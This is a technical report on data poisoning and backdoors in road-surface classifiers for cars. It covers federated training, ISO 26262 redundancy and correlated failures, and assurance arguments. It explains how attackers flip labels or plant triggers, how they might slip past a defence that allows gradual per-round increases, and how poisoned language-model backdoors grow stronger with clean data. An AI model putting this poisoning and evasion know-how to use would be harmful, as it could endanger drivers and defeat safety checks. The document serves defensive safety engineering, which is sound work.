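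Later work on defences has mostly continued to test large shares of malicious participants rather than dispute the argument. Rahman and colleagues cite Shejwalkar and colleagues for the point that the damage can be limited when very few participants are malicious, then study shares of up to 40%. Their results at the lower end fit the argument, since with 10% attackers the AntiFLipper defence made little difference (accuracy was 74.1% with it and 74.3% without a defence). With 30% attackers, it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 72.4%.

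For the flooded dip, this makes federated training safer than central training in one respect. In the running case, one annotator corrupted 12% of the water class by relabelling 120 images. To corrupt the same share in a fleet of 100,000 cars with similar images, an attacker would need about 12,000 cars. A single owner could easily carry out an attack using a published method, as the feasibility rating for that path indicated, but it would have almost no effect.

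A small number of cars might still be enough in at least three ways. The most plausible follows from how Liu and Papadimitratos describe their 40 vehicles, which could be cars in one urban area that retrain the model after a sudden change in the weather. Twelve malicious cars are 30% of that group but 0.012% of a fleet of 100,000. Participation is voluntary, so an attacker with a dozen cars could wait for a storm and offer them all. This could endanger the rest of the fleet only if the manufacturer uses the resulting model elsewhere.

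Water images may also be rare. Suppose all 100 malicious cars have them, but only 2% of the 99,900 honest cars do. The attackers are then 0.1% of the fleet but nearly 5% of the cars with water images. By the figures above, that is still too few to do much harm, but 2,000 malicious cars would be about half of the cars with water images.

Finally, one piece of malware could take over every car with the same security flaw. Liu and Papadimitratos allow for honest vehicles that malware later compromises. An attacker who controls thousands of cars might be able to interfere with their driving directly, which would be more serious than poisoning their training data. Poisoning would still give that attacker a way to affect cars without the flaw.

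Honest vehicles supply no examples that contradict a backdoor, so a small share of malicious vehicles might achieve more with one than with flipped labels. The three road-surface defences are designed to detect flipped labels, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors.

### What changes in the hazard analysis

The hazardous event at the flooded dip is still ASIL C regardless of who supplied the labels, but federated training does change the threat analysis. With central training, the labelled dataset was outside the vehicle and therefore outside the scope of ISO/SAE 21434. In federated training, the images, labels and training software are in series-production cars, so the standard covers them. The server that combines the updates remains outside its scope.

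The manufacturer also has a new kind of supplier. A labelling company has a contract, and the manufacturer can audit its work. A car owner has neither been trained to label roads nor agreed to any inspection. The requirement for an audit of 299 images is impossible to meet without the images, so the manufacturer has to move the check from the data to the finished model. One possible requirement is:

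*The manufacturer shall release a new model only if it labels at most 50 of 1,000 independently labelled images of standing water "dry".*

A clean model, with an attack success rate of 3.4%, would mislabel about 34 images and almost always pass. The undefended poisoned model would mislabel about 330 and fail. DEFEND's model, at 5.4%, would fail about two times in three, even though DEFEND's average results across all its tasks are as good as those without an attack. Manufacturers would therefore need to collect and label some images centrally, even if the fleet supplies all the training data.

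A fixed limit is important because DEFEND's own check compares each model only with the previous one and allows the attack success rate to rise by up to 10 points per round. An attacker who raised it by five points each round would never trigger the check. The rate could also rise gradually over a series of releases, because a federated model can keep learning for as long as the cars are on the road. The hazard analysis remains valid as long as the function and its driving situations stay the same, but test results apply only to the parameters that were tested, so each release needs its own test results.

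HARA also has no rating for how many vehicles have the same fault at once. An update can reach all 100,000 cars within days. At the earlier example's rate of 300 dangerous approaches a year, one week with the undefended poisoned model would add 1.7 dangerous misreadings on average, and many more if there was a storm that week.

Releasing the model to 1,000 cars first would reduce that figure to 0.017. Those cars would encounter ordinary standing water about 580 times in the week, and the poisoned model would misclassify about 190 of these encounters, compared with 20 for a clean one. If the cars record wheel slip on roads classified as dry, the manufacturer has a good chance of noticing the difference before the other 99,000 receive the update. A backdoor would probably go undetected in both this trial and the test on 1,000 images, unless one of the cars encountered the trigger.

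## Independent faults: why redundant perception can fail together

A manufacturer that cannot rule out poisoning in its camera classifier can give the car a second way to recognise standing water. Suppose it adds a lidar and trains another model to judge the road surface from the strength of the returning laser light. The car now has two channels, each made up of a sensor and the software that interprets its data, and the planner slows the car if either channel reports water. The car enters a flooded dip too fast only if both channels report dry road, so the benefit of the second channel depends on how often both are wrong together.

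### ASIL decomposition and dependent failure analysis

Part 9 of ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a safety requirement between two elements if each can fulfil it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. The elements can then have lower ASILs than the original requirement. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) say they know of no other way to lower a learned component's ASIL once HARA is complete.

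If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two new levels in each permitted split add up to the original level.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

The requirement to slow down for standing water is rated ASIL C. The manufacturer could develop the camera channel to ASIL B and the lidar channel to ASIL A. Or it could leave the camera classifier at QM and add a simple monitor developed to ASIL C, which Morikawa and Matsubara describe as one of the most popular safety measures.

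Either split requires a dependent failure analysis. Engineers look for common causes, where one event makes both elements fail, and for cascades, where one element's failure makes the other fail. A loose connector that supplies power to both sensors would be a common cause. According to *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components* (Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues, 2024), the standard requires engineers to consider shared inputs, communication, interfaces and resources, components of identical type, systematic coupling, and insufficient immunity to the environment.

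Training data is not on the list, though it could come under shared inputs or systematic coupling. An engineer who takes "inputs" to mean electrical signals would check the cables and find that the camera and lidar have separate ones, and might then stop without checking the training data.

### The argument for multiplying the probabilities

The case for a second channel usually goes like this:

1. The camera channel misreads standing water with a known probability *p*.
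2. The lidar channel also misreads it with probability *p*.
3. An error in one channel does not change the chance of an error in the other.
4. Therefore both misread it with probability *p* × *p*.

If each of two channels fails independently on 1 approach in 10,000, both fail on 1 approach in 100 million. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes this kind of argument for automated vehicles. It criticises designs that combine camera, radar and lidar into a single channel, because the subsystems are not independent even though the sensors' fields of view overlap.

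Assuming independent faults is attractive partly because it makes testing affordable. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that direct evidence of better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than a trillion euros. With two independent channels, each can fail far more often than the whole system is allowed to, so the estimate drops to about 52 million images.

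A backdoor already undermines the first two premises, since a test without the trigger gives a value of *p* that is too low. But the conclusion can be badly wrong even if both values are correct. Let *r* be the correlation between the two channels' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Correlation is the covariance divided by *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance is the joint failure probability minus *p*². Rearranging gives

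joint failure = *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

The table shows the result for *p* = 0.0001.

| Correlation *r* | Both channels fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | – |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 2 times as often |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 1 million | 100 times |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 times |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times |

When *p* is small, *r* is roughly the chance that one channel fails given that the other has failed. If *r* is 0.5, the lidar channel catches only about half of the camera channel's errors, however rare those errors are.

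Even a correlation of 0.01 removes most of the saving in test data. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that it raises the number of images required from 52 million to about 37 billion. They also show that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For the two water channels, either approach requires roughly 300 million independent test cases. A manufacturer can't use redundancy to avoid this testing unless it has some other reason to believe that the errors are independent.

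### Separately written programs

Engineers borrowed the idea of independent failures from hardware. Two pumps will probably wear out at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that independence does not immediately follow for software, where the faults are in the design.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

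The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than this average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs. One from California failed on 936, including all 323 of those, so it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

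Some of the shared failures came from the same gap in knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the comparison's limited precision. The experiment used short student programs and a single problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

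Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, report that adding a second, different program typically makes failures 10 to 100 times rarer. If each program has a small probability *p* of failing, this corresponds to a correlation between their failures of 0.1 to 0.01. That's a substantial benefit, but if the programs failed independently with *p* at 0.0001, failures would be 10,000 times rarer.

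### Separately trained networks

Neural networks' errors seem even more strongly correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They varied the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of layers) and the method for choosing the starting parameters.

| What differs between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
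|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture and starting method | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Separate data helped, but a different architecture made almost no difference. Strongly penalising pairs of networks during training for making the same mistakes reduced the correlation on letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Even five networks, each about 91% accurate, were all wrong on about 4% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one letter in 100,000.

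These networks make far more errors than a vehicle could tolerate, so their correlations may not apply to more accurate ones. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tested more accurate classifiers on 10,000 handwritten digits. One network made 42 errors and a close variant made 49. Both were wrong on 24 images, compared with the 0.2 expected if their errors were independent, and they gave the same wrong answer on 21 of them. The correlation is again about 0.5. The overlap is less surprising because the two networks were similar and had the same training data, but a network with a quite different design also made 25 of the first network's 42 errors.

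The planner could not rely on low confidence to detect a shared error. In the letter experiment, errors coincided almost perfectly on the half of the images that the networks classified most confidently, even when all three factors differed. Some of this overlap may come from mislabeled test images, since two networks that both read such an image correctly are both marked wrong.

Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better. When Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks a three-dimensional digit from five angles, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. The individual networks were less accurate, at 70% to 82%, but the result suggests that different sensors might help more than different software.

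### Camera and lidar on the same road

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same real sensor data from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Correlation |
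|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Part of the overall correlation arises because distant objects are hard for both sensors, but a correlation remains within each distance band. It is lowest close to the car and highest beyond 50 m. A car at 100 km/h needs 56 m to stop even on a dry road, so it must detect obstacles in the range where the correlation is highest.

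The miss rates are high partly because the dataset includes distant or hidden objects. The results also concern missed objects, not surface labels. Both detectors probably learned from the same labelled scenes, so the correlation could come from the labels as well as from the difficulty of the scene.

Cao and colleagues did not include radar, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its classification of sensor faults. As far as Possenti and colleagues know, they are the first to systematically catalogue how simultaneous faults of different kinds interact. Rain alone can affect all three sensors, because it scatters light on its way to the camera and the lidar and can leave water on the front of the radar.

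They also published a toolkit with 94 ways to corrupt camera, lidar and radar data. It could help measure shared errors across all three sensors, but so far they have used it only to show what the corrupted data look like. It covers faults that arise before the data reach the model, so it would not reproduce the effect of flipped labels.

### What poisoning adds

Hard inputs and bad weather cause shared errors by accident. An attacker can cause them deliberately by poisoning the training data, and may not need to interfere with both sensors. The annotations in *RCooper* (2024), a dataset recorded by roadside sensors, are based on the lidar data but are also used in camera experiments. This is efficient, but if the manufacturer reuses road-surface labels this way, an annotator who marks a puddle as "dry" creates a false label for both the camera image and the lidar scan. Both channels then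 learn the same mistake, even though they measure different things.

| Common cause | How it can affect both channels | Whether different sensors help |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dataset | One false label trains both models | No |
| Labelling contractor | The same corrupt annotator labels both datasets | No |
| Pretrained model | Both models inherit the same backdoor | Only if one sensor cannot detect the trigger |
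| Fleet update | One poisoned release replaces both models | No |

A common cause matters even if it is rare. Suppose *p* is 0.0001 and only one in 1,000 of each channel's failures has a cause that also defeats the other channel. Both channels then fail on about 1 approach in 9 million, instead of the 1 in 100 million expected if their failures were independent.

Adding a third channel trained on the same labels gives little extra protection. In simulations by Julitz and colleagues, a system that needs only one of its three parts to work became less reliable as a shared failure became more likely. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous wrong outputs from three or more learned components might count as a "safe fault", a category that ISO 26262 uses for combinations of at least three independent hardware faults, provided the components have different designs and are sufficiently independent.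 If the components were trained on the same poisoned labels, a single fault causes all the wrong outputs.

An attacker can also increase the correlation between the channels' errors by corrupting only one channel. Suppose the lidar channel misreads 10 of 100 flooded places, mostly those with a thin film of water, and the attacker poisons the camera channel so that it also misreads 10. If the camera's errors fall at random, both channels will misread the same place in one case on average. If the attacker flips labels only on images with a thin film, both might misread the same 10 places. Testing each channel separately shows a 10% error rate either way, so only a joint test reveals the difference.

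The attacker would have to know where the lidar channel is weak, perhaps from driving one of the cars in the rain. The damage is also limited, because the lidar channel still recognises the other 90 places. Corrupting labels that both channels use removes this limit.

### When the whole fleet has the same error

Cars that run the same model also have a common cause of failure. Suppose 20 of the manufacturer's cars pass a flooded bend during a storm, and each has a 3% chance of misreading it. The expected number of misreadings is 0.6, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are, the chance that five or more cars misread the bend is about 1 in 4,000. If the bend looks much the same to every car, they may all misread it or all get it right, in which case the chance that all 20 misread it is 3%.

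HARA gives the same rating in both cases because it covers one vehicle at a time. An emergency service would see a large difference between one crash and a pile-up of 20 cars.

The shared error can also affect the ratings. An analyst might rate a hazard as more controllable by assuming that an oncoming driver will slow down for the water and have time to avoid a car that has lost its grip. If the oncoming car has the same poisoned classifier and its driver relies on it, that car also arrives too fast. A car ahead whose classifier labels the road as dry will also not warn the cars behind it. An analyst who relies on other vehicles to avoid the crash should therefore check whether they run the same model.

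### How to make the channels less dependent

Redundancy can still help. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels, different training data and software tools, and separate teams for development and testing. They also recommend weighing the benefits against the added complexity and larger attack surface.

Different sensors help if they respond to different physical properties of the road. The manufacturer needs to test both channels on the same flooded roads and count the errors they share. The correct labels for the test should come from an instrument that measures water depth, because an annotator could introduce the same false labels into the test. The channels will still share the weather, and possibly the power supply and calibration.

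To protect against poisoning, separate data must come from different sources. Gottschalk and colleagues split a single dataset, which would not give this protection. If 120 of 1,000 water images are falsely labelled "dry", a random split puts about 60 of them in each half, so both models train on data in which about 12% of the water images have false labels. None of these correlation experiments used poisoned data, so they do not show how much separate sources would help.

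The manufacturer should trace where each image, label and pretrained model came from, since two contractors may use the same subcontractor. The risk also depends on how the planner combines the channels. Suppose each of two contractors has a 1% chance of employing a corrupt annotator. If the planner slows down only when both channels detect water, one corrupt annotator is enough to keep the car from slowing, and the chance of having at least one is about 2%. If it slows down when either channel detects water, an attacker generally needs a corrupt annotator at both contractors, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 if the contractors are independent. This second rule also causes more needless braking, because a false alarm in either channel slows the car.

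An update may also make evidence that two channels are independent out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer networks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of 170,603 test cases that it had previously classified correctly. They point out that retraining a camera network could similarly remove its ability to compensate for a weakness in the lidar, although they did not test this. The manufacturer therefore needs to repeat the joint test for every release.

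A simple safety channel can work without training data. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design with a geometric lidar algorithm that has no learned parts. The algorithm is mathematically guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the safety channel stops the car.

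The researchers wanted to reduce unnecessary stops by letting this channel use some results from the learned system. They prove that it must not use any result that the monitored function also depends on. For example, if a learned program removes raindrops from the image for the road-surface classifier, the classifier's monitor must not use the cleaned image. If the program also removes the reflections on the water, the classifier and a monitor using the same image could both fail.

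They allow the safety channel to use lane detection because, in their model, neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. But both may learn from the same dataset, which their dependency diagram omits. Poisoned data could therefore make both fail together, a case they explicitly exclude from their guarantee. Their formulas show that a safety channel that uses lane information is then riskier than one that ignores it. If a fault passes along each link with a probability of one half, the chance of an unsafe result is 75% without a safety channel, 50% with one that ignores lane information, and 62.5% with one that uses it.

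This safety channel would not solve the water problem by itself, because it detects obstacles that rise above the road, which a puddle does not. It might detect the stopped traffic beyond the flooded dip, but its guarantee assumes that the car can stop in time, and it may not if the channel calculates the stopping distance for a dry road. The simulations used clear weather and good roads, so they did not test this.

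A monitor for standing water would therefore have to treat the road as wet unless there is independent evidence that it is dry. The earlier rule based on the rain sensor does this while it is raining. That rule also suits the split that assigns ASIL C to the monitor and QM to the classifier, because the classifier's label alone can never permit a higher speed in the rain. The split that assigns ASIL B and ASIL A to two learned channels is harder to justify, because the manufacturer would have to show that no one could have corrupted both sets of training data.

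## Deterministic failure: what can be claimed about a model trained on suspect data

Suppose the manufacturer learns that one of its labelling contractors employed a corrupt annotator, but not which labels the annotator changed. The road-surface classifier trained on the contractor's labels is already in 100,000 cars. The claims engineers can still make about the classifier depend partly on what kind of failure a wrong label is. ISO 26262 distinguishes two kinds, and a poisoned model fits neither perfectly.

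### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure occurs unpredictably during a part's life and follows a probability distribution. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide for users of its safety-analysis software, adds that engineers can predict the failure rates with reasonable accuracy. Suppose the camera's processor fails 100 times per billion hours. The 100,000 cars are each driven 400 hours a year, or 40 million hours in total, so about four processors fail each year. Nobody can predict which cars will have the failures, but a spare processor in each car would help because two rarely fail at the same moment.

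A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause. According to Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, only a change in the design, the manufacturing process, the operational procedures, the documentation or something similar can eliminate that cause. If a programmer mistakenly writes "less than" instead of "greater than", every copy of the program fails whenever the same conditions recur, including the copy on a spare processor.

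From the outside, a systematic failure can still look random, because the conditions that set it off turn up by chance.

### Where a poisoned model fits

After training, the classifier's parameters are fixed, so the same image normally gets the same label. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and alter the last decimal places, but this can change the label only when two classes are almost tied. In this respect the poisoned classifier resembles the program with the wrong comparison sign.

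Training is less predictable. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, describes learning algorithms as "fundamentally stochastic" and classical software as essentially deterministic. Training usually starts from random parameters and processes the images in a random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. The same poison can work in one and fail in the other.

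*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) measured this kind of variation for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that modify a language model. With 22 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 68.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across three runs. Much of the difference between runs came from which examples were randomly selected. With 23 or 24 examples, it worked more than 90% of the time, and the runs hardly differed. For image classifiers, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports one average success rate of 46.8%, plus or minus 37 points. That paper studies how to predict which images are hard to poison, so the target image probably accounts for some of the spread.

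An attack's success also depends on the developer's choices. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the success of poisoning and backdoor attacks is highly sensitive to the test setup. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that many attacks work less well if the victim uses a different network architecture, training algorithm or set of random image alterations.

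The manufacturer therefore cannot use the number of false labels to determine how dangerous its classifier is. Even if one model is harmless, the next one trained on the same data may not be.

The finished model's error is also a rate, but of a different kind from the processor's. An attack success rate of 38% means that the model misreads 38 of 100 particular images and would misread the same 38 if tested again, not that each puddle has a 38% chance of being misread each time a car passes. The rate therefore depends on which images are tested. Suppose the model misreads half of all deep pools and a tenth of all thin films. With the same parameters, it fails on 14% of the images in a test set with 10% deep pools and on 22% in a region where 30% of the puddles are deep.

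*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) makes this dependence explicit. A safety requirement has the form "for every input that meets the assumptions, the output meets the guarantee". Nobody can check every input, so the developer instead requires the output to meet the guarantee for a large enough share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs on the road. Nobody knows those weights exactly for driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. The simplest estimate counts all test inputs equally and is accurate only if they resemble what cars encounter.

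### The view that learned software fails like any other

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that the failures of learned components need no special treatment. They accept that a learned component can have unusual faults, for instance in its training set, but say that such faults can only raise the error rate, which shows up as "an incorrect output for some input". Most software failures take that form too, so they conclude that the standard's existing recommendations for failure analysis apply.

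For the hazard analysis, this seems right, because the rating does not depend on the cause.

The argument is weaker for the error rate. A backdoor barely raises the error rate on ordinary images, and an attack that only changes wrong labels from "wet" to "dry" makes a model more dangerous without raising it.

The larger difference is in finding the fault. A programmer can compare a program with its specification and correct the faulty line. For a learned model, the training data serve as the specification, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out is always incomplete. Flipped labels also make it wrong. Salay and colleagues note that a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so a classifier that reports water as dry may be reproducing its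 training labels faithfully.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, observe that ordinary programs also have an error rate, but that ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development instead of measuring it. They then estimate how much of the standard's set of recommended software methods remains usable for machine learning, counting highly recommended methods double.

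| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the program | 50% | 52% |
| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the program | 26% | 97% |

A road-surface classifier has no full specification, and its internal workings cannot be interpreted. A method must work despite both problems, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. The 2017 argument holds for the form of the failure, but many of the methods normally used to find its cause do not apply.

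### The objection to hardware-style failure rates

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) objects to quoting a failure rate for software as one would for a processor, which developers may be tempted to do with a model they cannot inspect. Techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis come from hardware, where engineers know how often parts break and how long repairs take. Software fails systematically, so Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure its safety through random failures, and a distraction from the design problems that cause real failures. Khlaaf considers such techniques even less suitable for machine learning because of its scale and complexity.

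Suppose a supplier reports that a poisoned classifier makes one dangerous misreading per 10,000 hours. Unlike a processor's failure rate, which is a property of the part, this figure reflects the roads the test cars happened to use. An attacker who puts the trigger beside a flooded bend can cause the next misreading within minutes.

But Khlaaf's objection does not rule out every use of failure rates. ISO 21448 calls for quantitative acceptance criteria, and a failure rate measured on a stated set of images is a legitimate basis for comparing two models or rejecting a bad one. It is a mistake, however, to apply that rate to other roads, or to multiply it by another channel's rate as if each failed purely at random.

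Khlaaf proposes starting from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, and looking for hazards within it. This would help with a classifier that nobody trained for snow, but it helps less against poisoning, because the flooded dip lies inside the domain and the attacker can choose a trigger that is also inside it.

### What 14,550 images without a failure would prove

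The friction test set that Liu and Papadimitratos used has 14,550 images. Suppose a classifier labelled all of them correctly. This is hypothetical, because even their clean models read 3.7% to 6.4% of the water images as dry. If the true failure rate is *p* and the images are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three, used earlier for the incident record:

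*p* ≈ 3/*n* = 3/14,550 ≈ 0.02%

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 0.02% for inputs drawn in the same way as the test images. The limit depends on which inputs the claim covers.

| Inputs | Independent test cases | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All surfaces, mixed as in the test set | 14,550 | 0.02% |
| Standing water, if it makes up a sixth of the images | 2,425 | 0.12% |
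| Standing water, if those images show only 100 different puddles | About 100 | About 3% |
| Standing water beside the attacker's trigger | 0 | None |

The third row applies if the model responds the same way to all images of one puddle, so more images of that puddle add almost no evidence. In the last row, a model can have a perfect score and still have a failure rate of 100%.

Enlarging the test set would only slowly improve the chance of detecting the attack. In the earlier example, 20 of the fleet's 3 million yearly approaches to standing water took place beside the trigger. Even with test images drawn from exactly this traffic, the manufacturer would need about 450,000 images of water to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. The attack's 18 misreadings make up only 0.0006% of all approaches, so showing that the failure rate is far below 0.02% would not rule them out.

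Burton recommends choosing some test inputs on purpose, for instance to cover every class of situation and its extremes. This is a good way to find weaknesses that engineers can imagine, such as glare on a thin film of water. But a trigger could be almost any object, so the tester would have to guess it.

### Why removing the cause is hard

The definition of a systematic failure suggests finding the cause and changing it. Dismissing the annotator and requiring a second reviewer would remove the cause for future data, and deleting the false labels would clean the dataset. But neither would change the classifier in the cars, because its parameters still reflect every training step that used those labels.

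The thorough remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the suspect data. This takes computing time, and the manufacturer may lose most of its pictures of water if it has to discard everything the contractor labelled. Retraining also invalidates earlier evidence. Salay and colleagues point out that different training runs can produce structurally distant models even when the models behave similarly, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

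Machine unlearning tries to avoid full retraining by estimating what the bad data contributed and removing only that. In a fleet, the server can approximate this by subtracting a vehicle's past updates. With central training, one batch usually mixes images from many sources, so the developer has no separate update to subtract. Further training on clean data is simpler, but the lane-detection experiments by Liao and colleagues showed that it may not be enough.

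All of these remedies also require the manufacturer to know which data to remove, and automatic dataset cleaning is unreliable. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports experiments on language models in which every data-level defence tested left the poison partly effective.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

A manufacturer cannot rely on a much larger amount of clean data to dilute suspect data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found that adding the clean data can strengthen the suspect data's effect.

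Their simplest experiment used a small, fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits. The poison consisted of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the false label "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. They then repeated the training with 9,000 additional images of 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch. Over 20 runs, the network then classified an average of 60.5% of the patched test digits as 7, but at most 0.3% of those without the patch.

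Without the clean images, the network could fit the poison by learning that anything shaped like a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 is a 7. The clean images contradict this rule, so only the patch separates them from the poisoned images. The network therefore learns to rely on the patch, even for digits that the attacker never poisoned. More data alone did not produce this effect. When the researchers added 9,000 correct images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, the figure fell to 6.2%.

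They found the same effect in two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for other users. Training for longer on Michael's lists alone did not have this effect.

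Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model as a possible explanation. If there are *n*(*p*) poisoned and *n*(*c*) clean examples, the strength of the backdoor is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*(*p*) + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*(*c*)))

Here *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, apart from the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the unwanted behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. The formula does not explain why a very large amount of poison can work without clean data, as it did in Gemma-3-4b-it.

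The study tested a classifier of tiny digit images, using poison the researchers built themselves, so its results do not measure driving perception. The digit poison was also harmful on its own. The network read patched images of 0 to 4 as 7 with or without the clean data, so an auditor who tested those digits would have noticed the errors.

Still, the result undermines a plausible safety check, which is to test a model trained on the suspect batch alone. Suppose a contractor delivers pictures of flooded roads that all show the same sign and carry the label "dry". An engineer might train a trial model on this batch, find that it does not react specially to the sign on other surfaces, and accept the batch. Adding the manufacturer's own pictures of flooded roads without the sign could then teach the final model to classify flooded roads as dry when the sign is present. The engineer therefore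 has to test the model trained on the final mixture. Clarke and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, removing features that identify a data source before mixing. For road images, these might include a logo in the corner of the frame or the reflection of one contractor's dashboard.

### Four steps of an assurance argument

The manufacturer needs evidence that holds even if failures are not random and their cause remains. Such evidence usually goes into a safety case, a document that supports every safety claim with stated evidence and reasoning. For the suspect classifier, the argument could have four steps.

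| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few people could have corrupted the data | Provenance records | Who supplied each image and label, and whether anyone changed them later |
| The data and the model show no sign of a known attack | Scans | That a particular search found nothing |
| A limited number of bad examples cannot change the output | Certified training | That the label for a given image would be the same without them |
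| A wrong label does not lead to a crash, or does not go unnoticed for long | Monitoring in service | How the cars have behaved on the roads they have used |

### Provenance

A provenance record lists where each image came from, who labelled it and which training runs used it. With digital signatures, the manufacturer can also show that nobody has changed the data since the annotator submitted them, but not that the labels were correct when submitted.

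In the federated training system that Liu and Papadimitratos describe, vehicles sign in with certificates valid for minutes to hours. These hide the owner's identity but let the server link one vehicle's updates within a training run. A separate authority can revoke the certificates of a vehicle that misbehaves. The certificates authenticate the sender of an update but do not verify its content.

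Provenance records are most useful once something has gone wrong. If the manufacturer knows that the corrupt annotator labelled 2,000 images, it can recheck those instead of all 6,000 and find out which models used them. The records also show the maximum number of labels any one person could have falsified, which the certified methods require as an input. ISO/PAS 8800 would be a natural framework for managing such records.

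### Scanning for poison and backdoors

Some scans examine the dataset for images that look unusual for their label. Others examine the finished model, for example by searching for a small pattern that makes the model assign many images to the same class. If a scan finds that a yellow square makes the model classify every surface as dry, the manufacturer has strong evidence of a backdoor and knows what to test. A scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor.

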